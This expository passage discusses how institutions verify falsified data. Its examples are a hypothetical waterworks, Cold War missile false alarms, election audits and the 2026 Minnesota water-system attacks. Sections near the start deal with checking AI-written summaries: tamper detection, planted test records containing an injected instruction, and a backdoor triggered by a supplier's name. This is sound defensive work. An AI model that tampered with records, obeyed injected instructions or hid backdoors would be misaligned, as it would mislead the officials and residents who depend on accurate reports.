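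These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small by today's standards, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Roger and colleagues also built the false all-clears themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, so the tests measured how well tampering could be detected, not how often it occurs.

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, followed it with *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which looks for a way to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that nobody has a sure way to recover what a model knows. Institutions therefore can't verify a summary by asking the system whether it is true, and have to compare it with the records.

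### Five practical checks

Read-only access should be the default. A system that can't change the database can't delete the 0.8 for any reason. If the waterworks wants the system to suggest corrections, it can add them to a separate list for a person to approve, while the original readings stay in place. The summary can still be wrong, and a clerk may copy a false figure from it into the database. Approval can also become a formality when one person must approve 200 corrections in a day.

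The institution should keep a log of the records the system read, its instructions, the model version and the text it produced. The log should be tamper-evident, and the system shouldn't be able to edit it. If Monday's report turned out to be misleading, for example, staff could check whether the system had received Saturday's readings. They couldn't tell from the log whether those readings were accurate. If the log includes the model's explanation of its choices, that explanation may also be false.

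Each statement in the summary should link to the raw record behind it. An ordinary program can then check whether "lowest depth 3.1 m" matches the linked reading. The program could also calculate the most important figures itself (the lowest depth, the number of missing readings and the number of alarms) and print them above the AI's text. Links can't reveal what the summary leaves out, because omitted information has no link to check. They are also little help with a statement such as "no unusual events", which depends on every record from that night.

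Staff should also compare a random sample of summaries with the records. The checker should write down the main facts from the records before opening the AI's version, since anyone who first reads that it was "a quiet night" will tend to look for evidence of that. The checker should also look at alarms the system filtered out. These checks will often miss rare errors. Even if staff check 60 summaries and find no serious errors, they can be only about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 5%. At one summary a week, checking 60 takes more than a year, and the supplier may have changed the model by then.

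Staff can test the system faster with planted records, because they already know the right answers. They copy an ordinary week's records and add a few events, such as a drop to 0.8 metres, a three-hour gap in the readings, a complaint that contradicts the display, and a complaint containing a harmless instruction to the software. They then check whether the summary reports each event and ignores the instruction. They should leave some copies unchanged, to catch a system that raises an alarm every time. The test has to stay separate from the live database, or an official might act on an event that never happened.

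A test needs more than a handful of planted events. If the system leaves out 10% of such events, a test with 10 of them has a 65% chance of catching at least one omission, and a test with 30 has a 96% chance. Staff should vary the wording and the time of day, because a system may handle obvious examples well and still miss the awkward ones in real records. They will also find only the failures they thought to test for, so a backdoor triggered by one supplier's name will go unnoticed until somebody plants a record containing that name.

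## Comparing independent sources

If a waterworks controller reports a false tank depth of 3.1 metres, the database, the operator display and the AI-written summary will all show 3.1 as well. Two sources are independent only if an attacker can't falsify both with the same act. A shared login, supplier, clock or person therefore matters more than the number of matching readings. A technician's reading shares none of these with the controller, provided the technician looks into the tank rather than copying the depth from the display.

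### What a shared login does to the odds

Suppose the official has three sources for the tank's depth, and an attacker has a 5% chance of falsifying each one in a given year. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three are false is 1 in 8,000:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

Now suppose that one administrator's login can change all three, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing it:

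0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

The chance is now about 1%, some 80 times higher. Adding a fourth source under the same login would hardly help, because the login's 1% risk would remain. Protecting the login better, so that its risk falls to 0.1%, would cut the total to about 0.11%.

Nobody knows the true percentages for a real waterworks. Even without a shared login, multiplying them understates the risk, because an attacker who has falsified one source has a good reason to try to falsify the next.

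Taking a vote has the same weakness. The table shows the chance that most of the sources are false, using the same percentages.

| Sources | No shared login | One shared login |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

If an intruder uses the login to write a false depth of 3.1 into three records and a technician sees 0.8, three of the four sources will agree on the false depth. Staff should group sources by what they share and count each group once. In the drinking-water decision, the three facts that shared a database would count as one source.

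### How many false sources a group can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) that software can work out the true state of a system from its sensors only if fewer than half of the sensors give false readings. If two depth sensors show 3.1 and two show 0.8, no calculation can show which pair is false. Software can therefore correct for at most one false sensor out of three or four, or two out of five or six.

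Many real systems tolerate fewer false sensors. A system can correct *q* false sensors only if every difference between two possible states shows up on more than 2*q* sensors. In the waterworks' check with three flow meters, extra flow to the east changed only two readings, which is too few to identify even one false meter. A fourth meter on the western pipe wouldn't settle a dispute about the eastern flow, because extra flow to the east wouldn't change its reading.

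The result assumes an accurate linear model of the system, readings without random error, an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout, and unlimited computing time. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings can take impractically long in a large system, so Fawzi and his colleagues also give a faster method, which may correct for fewer false sensors.

Institutions that have to agree among themselves face a stricter limit. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) describes a group of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan and can communicate only by messenger. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes at least four generals, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

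To see why three institutions aren't enough, suppose a waterworks tells a laboratory that the tank is full and tells the health office that it is nearly empty. When the laboratory and the health office compare what they were told, the laboratory can't tell whether the waterworks gave two different answers or the health office is misreporting what it heard. In the earlier problem, a sensor sending false readings couldn't send different readings to different recipients, because all the sensors reported to one place.

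Signatures solve the laboratory's problem because the health office can forward the signed message it received. According to University of Wisconsin notes on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, if signatures can't be forged, a solution exists whenever at least two generals are loyal. The signed messages would prove that the waterworks sent conflicting messages, but they wouldn't show how much water is in the tank.

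Both results assume a maximum number of false participants, and neither gives the probability of exceeding it. One stolen login can let an attacker falsify the data from every sensor at once.

### A test of detectors that combine sources

Some institutions use software that raises an alarm when several sources are inconsistent with each other, then feed the same sources into a second model that supports a decision. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (October 2026), Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues measured how far an attacker could shift the decision without setting off the alarm.

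A "visibility margin" was calculated for every group of sources that an attacker might control. This is the smallest response that a false input must cause in the detector for each unit of harm it does to the decision. If the margin is zero, the attacker can make small harmful changes that the detector doesn't respond to.

Most of their tests used recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig, which covered 2,205 operating cycles and 17 channels of data such as temperature and vibration. The decisions concerned the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. One detector raised false alarms on about 3% of normal cycles and caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But when the researchers paired each decision with groups of one to four channels, the margin was zero for 64.7% of the pairs. This detector had reduced 85 measurements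 to eight before comparing them, and a version that kept all 85 had no zero margins.

The sources that mattered most varied with the decision. An attacker who controlled one temperature channel and one vibration channel could barely affect the judgement about the cooler, but could shift the judgement about the accumulator roughly 160 times as far.

The second dataset, on crop yields in India, had five sources: rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser and acreage. Of the 31 possible groups of these sources, six let an attacker shift the predicted yield without triggering the detector. With the same detector, directly checking the fertiliser figures reduced the six groups to two, and checking acreage as well left none.

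The researchers also tested whether staff could use the margin to decide which cases to check first. In 94 of the 680 cases from the hydraulic rig, they had found an attack that made a worn part look healthier without raising an alarm. With ten checks, staff would find a median of four such cases by starting with the smallest margins, two by starting with the cases closest to an alarm, and none by checking at random. They would also find four by starting with the cases where the attacker's sources most strongly influenced the decision. A small institution could therefore get much of the benefit without calculating margins, by first checking the sources most likely to change the official's decision.

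Most of the attacks assumed full knowledge of both models, although attacks planned on imperfect copies still did considerable harm. The margin describes small changes and poorly predicts the damage from larger ones. It had almost no correlation with harm across all the hydraulic cases. The researchers altered recorded data and didn't tamper with working sensors. One rig and one set of crop statistics also can't show how common such blind spots are elsewhere.

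### Missile warning in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The United States designed its missile warning system around two different physical effects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars on the ground then track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud might trigger a false alert from a heat sensor, but a radar would find no missile to track.

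On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing got onto the live warning display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers. All these screens showed the output of NORAD's computers, but because more than one site had received the warning, it didn't look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

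Sensor data showed that the alarm was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), says that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while the radars detected none. The satellites showed no matching launches either. Both systems were working normally, so the lack of detections was evidence that no missiles had been launched. Some of their data also bypassed NORAD and went to the other command posts, where officers noticed the contradiction within a minute.

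Brown wrote that officials had correctly judged the attack to be false in less than six minutes. According to another summary from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Brown had been closer to the events, but he was also reassuring the president about a system for which he was responsible. The cause also remained partly unexplained. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure.

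In June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer caused false alarms of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages giving the number of attacking missiles, normally zero, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that NORAD's own screen showed none because it received its data by another route. The fault returned three days later, and the crews started their engines again.

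Screens at the command posts showed different numbers of missiles in June 1980, which helped staff recognise the fault. An attacker would presumably send the same number to every post, as happened with the test scenario in 1979. Comparing screens would then be useless, and staff would again have to rely on the sensors.

Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what its computers were sending to the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater report that it then added a display of the outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The town could copy the first of these changes at almost no cost by having someone at the waterworks check the copy of the Monday report that the official receives.

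Political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials took too much comfort from these episodes. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if political tensions had been worse, the American response might have gone much further. A real missile test would have seemed to independently confirm the false display.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into one satellite's sensor. If so, all five detections had the same cause and didn't confirm each other. The next year,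 the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American bases from a very different angle, so that reflections could not affect both views at once.

Petrov also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. But the radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, so at first the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence against an attack.

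Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, though *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) notes that he apparently never claimed this. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet commanders planned to wait for positive confirmation of an attack before ordering a launch, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A satellite fault can't imitate those explosions, but detecting them comes too late to prevent the damage they cause.

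### Comparing an electronic vote count with paper

Some American states check electronic vote counts with a risk-limiting audit. Auditors draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they can't get it, they count all the paper ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that candidate actually lost, so a 5% limit doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the reported winner lost.

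Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points, and the risk limit is 5%. If the machines kept a record of each ballot that auditors can match to the paper, they can compare the two directly. Switching one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so at least 5% of the machine records must be wrong if the reported winner didn't win. The chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots would all match is then

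0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is below 5%, so 59 ballots without a mismatch are enough. Auditors usually draw a few more to allow for an occasional honest error.

Without matching machine records, auditors can use only the votes on the paper ballots. In one method, they start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser, and stop when it reaches 20. If the election was a tie, the number has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting that high. If the reported result is right, reaching 20 takes about 600 ballots on average.

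| Reported margin | Comparing each ballot with its machine record | Using the paper alone (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 59 | about 600 |
| 1 point | 598 | about 60,000 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many people voted. An audit can be this small because an attacker has to falsify many votes to change the winner of a large election. The audit doesn't confirm the exact number of votes.

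The paper also has to be independent of the machines. Malware in a scanner can't alter a ballot that a voter marked by hand. But if a machine prints the ballot and the voter doesn't read it, the same malware could falsify both the paper and the count. Officials have to guard the paper until the audit, since someone with a key to the storeroom could replace it.

### Comparing a ship's reported position with radar

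Most large ships broadcast their name and position by radio, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The crew can switch the transmitter off or make it send a false position. Radar on some satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud, whatever their transmitters are sending.

Suppose a tanker reports its position at 13:50, heading north at 15 knots, and a radar satellite passes overhead at 14:00. The tanker should by then be 2.5 nautical miles further north. If the radar image shows empty sea there and an unidentified ship 60 miles away, a coastguard has good reason to investigate.

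Not every mismatch is suspicious, because radar can miss small boats and many small boats don't have to carry AIS. A match doesn't prove the ship's identity, because the radar image shows only that a ship of about the right size is there, and another ship could be using the tanker's name. The broadcasts of nearby ships are poor confirmation of its position, because a false satellite-navigation signal can shift the reported positions of every ship in the area.

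### When two sources conflict

A conflict between sources is worth recording even before anyone can explain it. If the display shows 3.1 metres and a technician reports 0.8, averaging them gives 1.95, a depth that neither source supports. Staff could instead:

1. Write down both figures, with their times and origins, before anyone corrects either of them.
2. Look for an ordinary explanation, such as different units, different times or the wrong tank.
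3. Work out what else should be true if each figure were right. At 0.8 metres, residents on high ground would probably have weak pressure.
4. Check one of those things through a source that shares nothing important with the first two, for example by telephoning some of the residents.
5. If the conflict remains, give the official both figures and say what nobody has been able to confirm.

Sometimes a source is only partly right. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. Hart and Goldwater explain that the radar had detected part of a rocket about to fall out of orbit. The object was real, but the radar had misidentified it. Staff who dismissed the warning only because other sources disagreed would have been right that there was no attack,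 but they wouldn't have learned what could cause the radar to give a false warning.

When sources disagree, people are tempted to believe the more convenient figure. A depth of 3.1 metres means staff can go home, while 0.8 metres means calling out a repair crew at night. An attacker who wants to prevent a response will choose a figure that staff would prefer, so its convenience is no reason to trust it.

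Detail isn't a good reason to trust one source over another either. In 1979, the false display showed a complete attack with hundreds of missiles, while the satellites and radars correctly detected nothing. Software can invent a thousand readings as easily as one, so a database with a depth for every minute isn't necessarily more reliable than a note that says "low pressure, east side", even though it looks more authoritative. It makes more sense to ask how hard each source would be to falsify, and whether it would have shown something different if the tank were nearly empty. The technician isn't automatically right, since people misread gauges and sometimes lie.

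Staff can't act on a conflict between sources if they never see it. Software that merges several sources into one assessment may hide such conflicts, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. In June 1980, the warning boards displayed what the sensors had detected alongside the computer's output. The Department of Defense says this made duty officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning. An institution that uses AI to combine its sources should show the separate readings next to the result.

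### What extra sources cost

An independent source needs its own equipment, maintenance and often staff, and it can decay without anyone deciding to abandon it. The *Blog archive* of the Russian strategic nuclear forces project lists four working warning satellites in January 2024 and apparently three by March 2025, and describes the system as "not in good shape" that December. As satellites fail, operators have less satellite data to compare with the radar data. A new sensor can also give attackers another way into the network, so a float gauge that somebody reads by eye might serve the waterworks better than a second connected sensor.

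Adding sources produces more false alarms. If each source gives a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* sources, or about 5% for five sources and 18% for twenty. Sources can also disagree when nothing is wrong with the sensors. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically.

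Requiring two of the five sources to raise an alarm on the same day would cut false alarms from 5% of days to about 0.1%. But staff would then miss an attack that only one source can detect, such as water theft that a well-placed flow meter would reveal.

The missile warning system dealt with this by responding in stages. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless events, more than four a day, and another 78 about possible threats. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to the next stage, which brought in more senior officials. The last stage, which includes the president, had never taken place. Even so, Brown worried after the June alarms that staff might come to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff could have recognised a real attack if false data had come just before it. An attacker could cause harmless disagreements between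 sources for weeks until staff stopped investigating them.

A waterworks could also respond to disagreements in stages. Staff might make a phone call within the hour when a disagreement involves one source, and send a technician to the tank when it involves two independent sources. They should keep a record of the calls, because a source that disagrees with the others every Saturday night may be the only accurate one.

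## Deciding what is true during an attack

During an attack, staff may have to investigate using the same network, logins and email as the intruder. When St. Paul, Minnesota, found an intruder in July 2025, the suspicious activity involved accounts tied to a critical backup server, according to the City of St. Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026). Staff would normally check backups to find out whether somebody had changed a record.

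Conditions change while people investigate. If a technician reaches a water tank at two in the morning and measures a water level of 0.8 metres, that doesn't show whether the control display was right at midnight. At first, nobody may know whether there is an attack, because a failed radio link or a bad software update can also blank the display.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within two weeks of each other in November 2026. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes nationwide, delaying more than 10,000 flights. Konkel reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (2026) that officials blamed old technology and saw no sign of a cyberattack or of a link to a Microsoft outage earlier that week.

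The NSA's classified communications network went down the following week, and a specific explanation took a few days to emerge. DiMolfetta's *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (2026) reported that on 17 November there were no immediate signs of a cyberattack and that the outage was possibly linked to software upgrades. The agency referred to "routine maintenance" in ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). By 20 November the network appeared to be working again, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, had linked the outage to patches for PHP, software that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026).

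A statement that there are "no immediate signs" of an attack is weak evidence on the first day, when investigators have had hardly any time to look. An explanation that attributes the problem to specific software is stronger because engineers can test it, for instance by installing the same patch on a spare machine.

On 18 November, homeland security and intelligence leaders told a House committee that maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026). A day later, news broke that the Department of Agriculture's security centre had "uncovered a security incident" and that IT staff had taken several systems offline. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* that it was unclear who had broken in or whether they had taken any data.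 The officials may still have been right about the earlier failures, but anyone who had concluded that November's outages were all faults would have misjudged this one, because users can't tell from an outage whether a patch broke the system or staff switched it off to stop an intruder.

Fear of attacks can also cause faults. In DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix software flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Outages may therefore increase when many new flaws are discovered, even if nobody exploits them.

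### How much one alarm proves

Suppose someone has falsified 1 in every 1,000 readings. A check flags 99% of the falsified readings and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged reading is 99% certain to be false. Among 100,000 readings, though, the numbers would be:

| | Falsified | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 99 | 999 |
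| Also flagged by an independent second check | 98 | 10 |

After one alarm, the chance of tampering is only

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Genuine readings are so common that 1% of them outnumber the falsified ones by ten to one. In general, if *b* is the share of readings that someone has falsified (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

chance of tampering after an alarm = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

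Suppose staff make a second check that is just as accurate and shares nothing with the first, such as a technician measuring the depth by hand. If the second check also disagrees with the reading, the chance of tampering rises to 98 ÷ 108, or about 91%. If it agrees, the chance falls back to 0.1%.

A second program that reads the same database adds almost no evidence, because whatever set off the first program will usually set off the second. Even if the second program cleared one in ten of the false alarms, the chance that a remaining alarm was caused by tampering would rise only from 9% to about 10%.

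Checks can also fail together even when they don't share a database or a login. A thunderstorm might upset a depth sensor and a flow meter on the same night, so two alarms after a storm justify less than 91% confidence.

False readings tend to come in runs, since one attack or one broken sensor can produce hundreds in a row. Staff should therefore treat a run of alarms from one sensor as a single alarm.

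### The attacks on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. Operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing, and some could no longer control it. Effects across the affected states included flooding and loss of pressure.

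This was mainly an attack on availability, since operators lost their readings instead of receiving false ones. But at least one organisation noticed unexpected differences in controller programs at several of its sites and reported that someone had modified the project files. In the same month, TURNTAG changed settings elsewhere, and no one announced it. So staff who got their displays back still had reason to doubt them.

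WNOV (2026) reported that four Minnesota cities identified themselves and that the state classified the other systems as nonpublic. Security Today (2026) also names St. Cloud, but the other accounts don't confirm this.

| City | What staff lost | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Braham | Control of the well and treatment plant | Asked residents to save water, isolated the system and restarted the plant |
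| Plymouth | Contact with 14 wastewater pumping stations, and pressure readings from two water towers | Disconnected the systems and sent crews to the sites |
| Maple Plain | Some automatic controls | Switched to contingency procedures and declared a local emergency |
| South St. Paul | Some automatic controls | Switched to contingency procedures |

In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the pumping stations went offline at about 12:30 on Monday morning. Michael Thompson, the public works director, told CCX Media for *One Week Later* (2026) that wastewater could have backed up into basements if nobody had discovered the problem quickly. Staff disconnected the systems from the internet and switched to fully manual operation. "We just had to physically go out to lift stations or the water towers," Thompson told MPR News, to make sure they were running properly. The city restored the connections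 on Tuesday afternoon and monitored the system overnight, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). A week after the attack, crews were still making manual checks.

On Monday morning, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700, noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running. Mayor Nate George told MPR News, "There was power — but there was no controls". At about 9:30 the city announced that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason", and a few hours later it blamed a cyberattack (MPR News, *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems*, 2026). In the meantime, residents had only the water already in the tower.

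George said that public works staff restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that staff took manual control of the pump, and they may have done both. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that the city then kept the plant off the internet, so its two public works employees had to be inside the building to change anything. That is a heavy load for two people, and a plant may struggle to run by hand for a month even if it can do so for a day.

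Braham's staff decided that somebody had hacked the plant after learning that at least four other communities had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Their reasoning was sound because news of attacks on similar equipment raises the base rate. If 1 reading in 10 were false instead of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same check would mean a 92% chance of tampering. Similarly, Michigan towns began reporting suspicious activity soon after a federal alert described what to look for, and the state eventually counted nine affected systems, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

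On 11 July, 16 days before the attack, an ordinary fault cut the radio link between Maple Plain's water tower and treatment plant. Someone had disabled the alarms that should have reported the failure, and the town lost water pressure, according to the City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). Five days after the city announced these findings, the FBI and its partners added disabled alarms to the known effects of the AA26-097A attacks. Nothing published suggests that the failure on 11 July was an attack, but an operator who saw both events on a screen could easily have confused them.

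### Whether Minnesotans had to boil their water

Accounts of the July attacks disagree about boil-water notices, partly because they cover different areas. CISA says in its national alert that the activity led to such notices. McLaughlin places one in Clayton County, Georgia. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) states that there were none in Minnesota.

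Minnesota IT Services, a state agency, said that on Thursday 30 July there were no active requests for residents to change how they used drinking water, Stengle and Tucker report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (2026). The word "active" matters because Braham had asked residents to save water on Monday and withdrawn the request the same day. FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* omits the word and reports that the health department knew of no such request, which can't be right if a request to save water counts.

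Braham asked people to use less water, though, and didn't tell them to boil it. The City of Maple Plain's *Precautionary Boil Water Advisory* (2026), dated 11 July, concerns the radio fault. No Minnesota system is therefore known to have issued a boil-water notice because of the attacks. The state's wording doesn't quite rule out a brief notice in a system it hasn't named, but a notice has to reach every household, so it would be hard to keep out of the news.

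### What to do first

When staff doubt a display, they can use the last reading they trust to calculate how long they have to investigate. Suppose a technician looked into the tank at 6 pm and saw 2.5 metres of water. The tank's floor area is 100 square metres, and the town never uses more than 40 cubic metres an hour, so the depth can't fall faster than 0.4 metres an hour. Even if no water has flowed in since, the tank won't reach 1 metre before 9:45 pm. A burst pipe would drain it sooner, so staff shouldn't plan to use all of that time.

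They could then work in this order:

1. Set up a separate way to communicate. An intruder with access to staff email can read their plans and send false instructions. The Minnesota Department of Health gives water systems telephone numbers for reporting a breach, but office phones may run over the affected network, so staff need mobile numbers on paper. If that list exists, this takes minutes. If it doesn't, the first crew should leave while somebody else compiles it.
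2. Send people to measure. Plymouth had 16 sites to think about. If each visit takes 20 minutes, one crew needs more than five hours and four crews need 80 minutes, so they should start where damage would come soonest. Crews should take their reading before anyone tells them what the display shows.
3. Freeze automatic actions that depend on the doubtful data. In a 2025 failure in the Minneapolis suburbs, the computer controlling a water tower stopped communicating, and valves closed automatically and cut parts of the system off from each other, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*. Freezing has its own dangers, since a wastewater pump that nobody is running will let the pipes fill up. Someone should be ready to take over before staff switch the automation off, and mechanical safety devices should stay on.
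4. Prefer steps that can be undone. Braham's request to save water was easy to withdraw. In 2025, St. Paul disabled the suspicious accounts at once, restricted remote access two days later, and shut down the wider network the day after that. Going in stages kept more services running, but it also gave the intruder three more days in which parts of the network were still up. A mild step is a poor choice if it leaves the attacker in control.
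5. Write down what is known, and how. One person can do this while the others work, so it costs little time. Braham's first announcement is a good model, because it told residents what had stopped and admitted that the cause was unknown.

For the town's tank, the first half hour of the log might look like this:

| Time | What staff know | How they know it |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | The display shows 3.1 metres | Operator read the screen |
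| 1:15 | Two residents report weak pressure | Telephone calls, names noted |
| 1:40 | The depth is 0.8 metres | Technician looked into the tank |
| 1:40 | Cause of the difference unknown | Nobody has examined the controller |

The log also keeps people from acting on different versions of events. StateScoop reports that after an attack on the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, city manager Tom Joyce said he wished he had gathered senior staff, the police chief and the public information officer sooner so that everyone was "on the same page right away".

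### When to act and when to wait

If officials wait for certainty, the harm may happen first, and an attacker can prolong the doubt by causing new contradictions. If they act immediately, they may do the damage themselves. A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the harm that a justified warning would prevent, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary one. Warning residents is worthwhile if

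*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a threat has a 9% chance of being real, a warning is justified when the threat would do at least about ten times as much harm as a needless warning, while at 91% a tenth as much harm is enough. Contaminated drinking water could easily do ten times as much harm, so an official may be right to warn people even when the water is probably safe.

Waiting is worth considering when a better answer will come soon. If a technician can make an independent measurement in ten minutes, the result will change the 9% to either 91% or 0.1%. A laboratory test for bacteria takes much longer. The samples taken after the 2025 failure needed 16 to 18 hours to incubate, according to the Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*.

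Maple Plain was right to tell residents to boil their water on 11 July without waiting for laboratory results, which it expected the next afternoon. The tests found no bacteria, but the city couldn't have known that, and boiling water for a day is a small burden compared with an outbreak of disease. The city also didn't need to know whether a fault or an attacker had caused the loss of pressure, since dirty water could enter the pipes either way.

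The US government could wait to name the culprit in the Minnesota attacks. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but hadn't reached a definite conclusion. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Stengle and Tucker that experts should presume Iran was responsible unless evidence showed otherwise. That is reasonable advice for engineers, because it suggests which methods to look for. But a public accusation is much harder to take back, and the United States and Iran were already in a military conflict. Braham got its water running again without knowing who had stopped it, so the government lost little by investigating further before accusing anyone.

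### Distrust of true data

An attacker can also do harm by making officials reject correct data. If the tank really is down to 0.8 metres, an intruder might be able to delay the repair crew without changing the reading. They could forge a message from the sensor's manufacturer warning that the depth readings are unreliable, or tamper clumsily with an unimportant sensor so that staff stop believing the others.

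None of the four Minnesota cities reported anything like this, but several experts think the July attackers cared about public confidence. Alex Orleans of Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's cyberattacks generally seem to aim more at psychological effects than at destruction. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that one aim could be to undermine Americans' trust in their government to provide basic services. Both men were giving opinions about motive, not describing falsified readings. There is better evidence that warnings can make people too suspicious. In the *CT-GAN* experiment, radiologists who learned that some scans were fake began to reject genuine ones.

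Even honest staff with a good check can discard too much genuine data. In the base-rate example, discarding every flagged reading would remove 99 false readings and 999 genuine ones. Staff should therefore investigate each flagged reading and keep it, marked as doubtful, until somebody has made an independent measurement.

People can exploit this kind of doubt without hacking anything. Suppose a resident sends the town a photo of brown water from a kitchen tap, and an official who wants to avoid the problem replies that the picture is probably AI-generated. Legal scholars call the advantage that dishonest people gain from such doubt the liar's dividend. The official may be right about the photo but should have a reason for doubting it, and someone could check the water by visiting the kitchen and turning on the tap.

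Anyone who calls a record false should have to say which record, since when, and what would settle the question. Staff can also put a time limit on the doubt. For example, a log entry might read, "Depth reading doubtful since 01:10. Technician due at the tank at 01:40. Until then, assume the tank is low and save water." If the technician is late, the next shift can see from the entry what to assume and what they still have to check.

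## Restoring a trustworthy record

Even after the technician has measured the tank and residents have safe water, the waterworks still has false data in its systems. To repair the data, staff need to know when the tampering began, not just when somebody noticed it, because the start date determines which copies are clean and which past decisions are in doubt.

### Dating the first alteration

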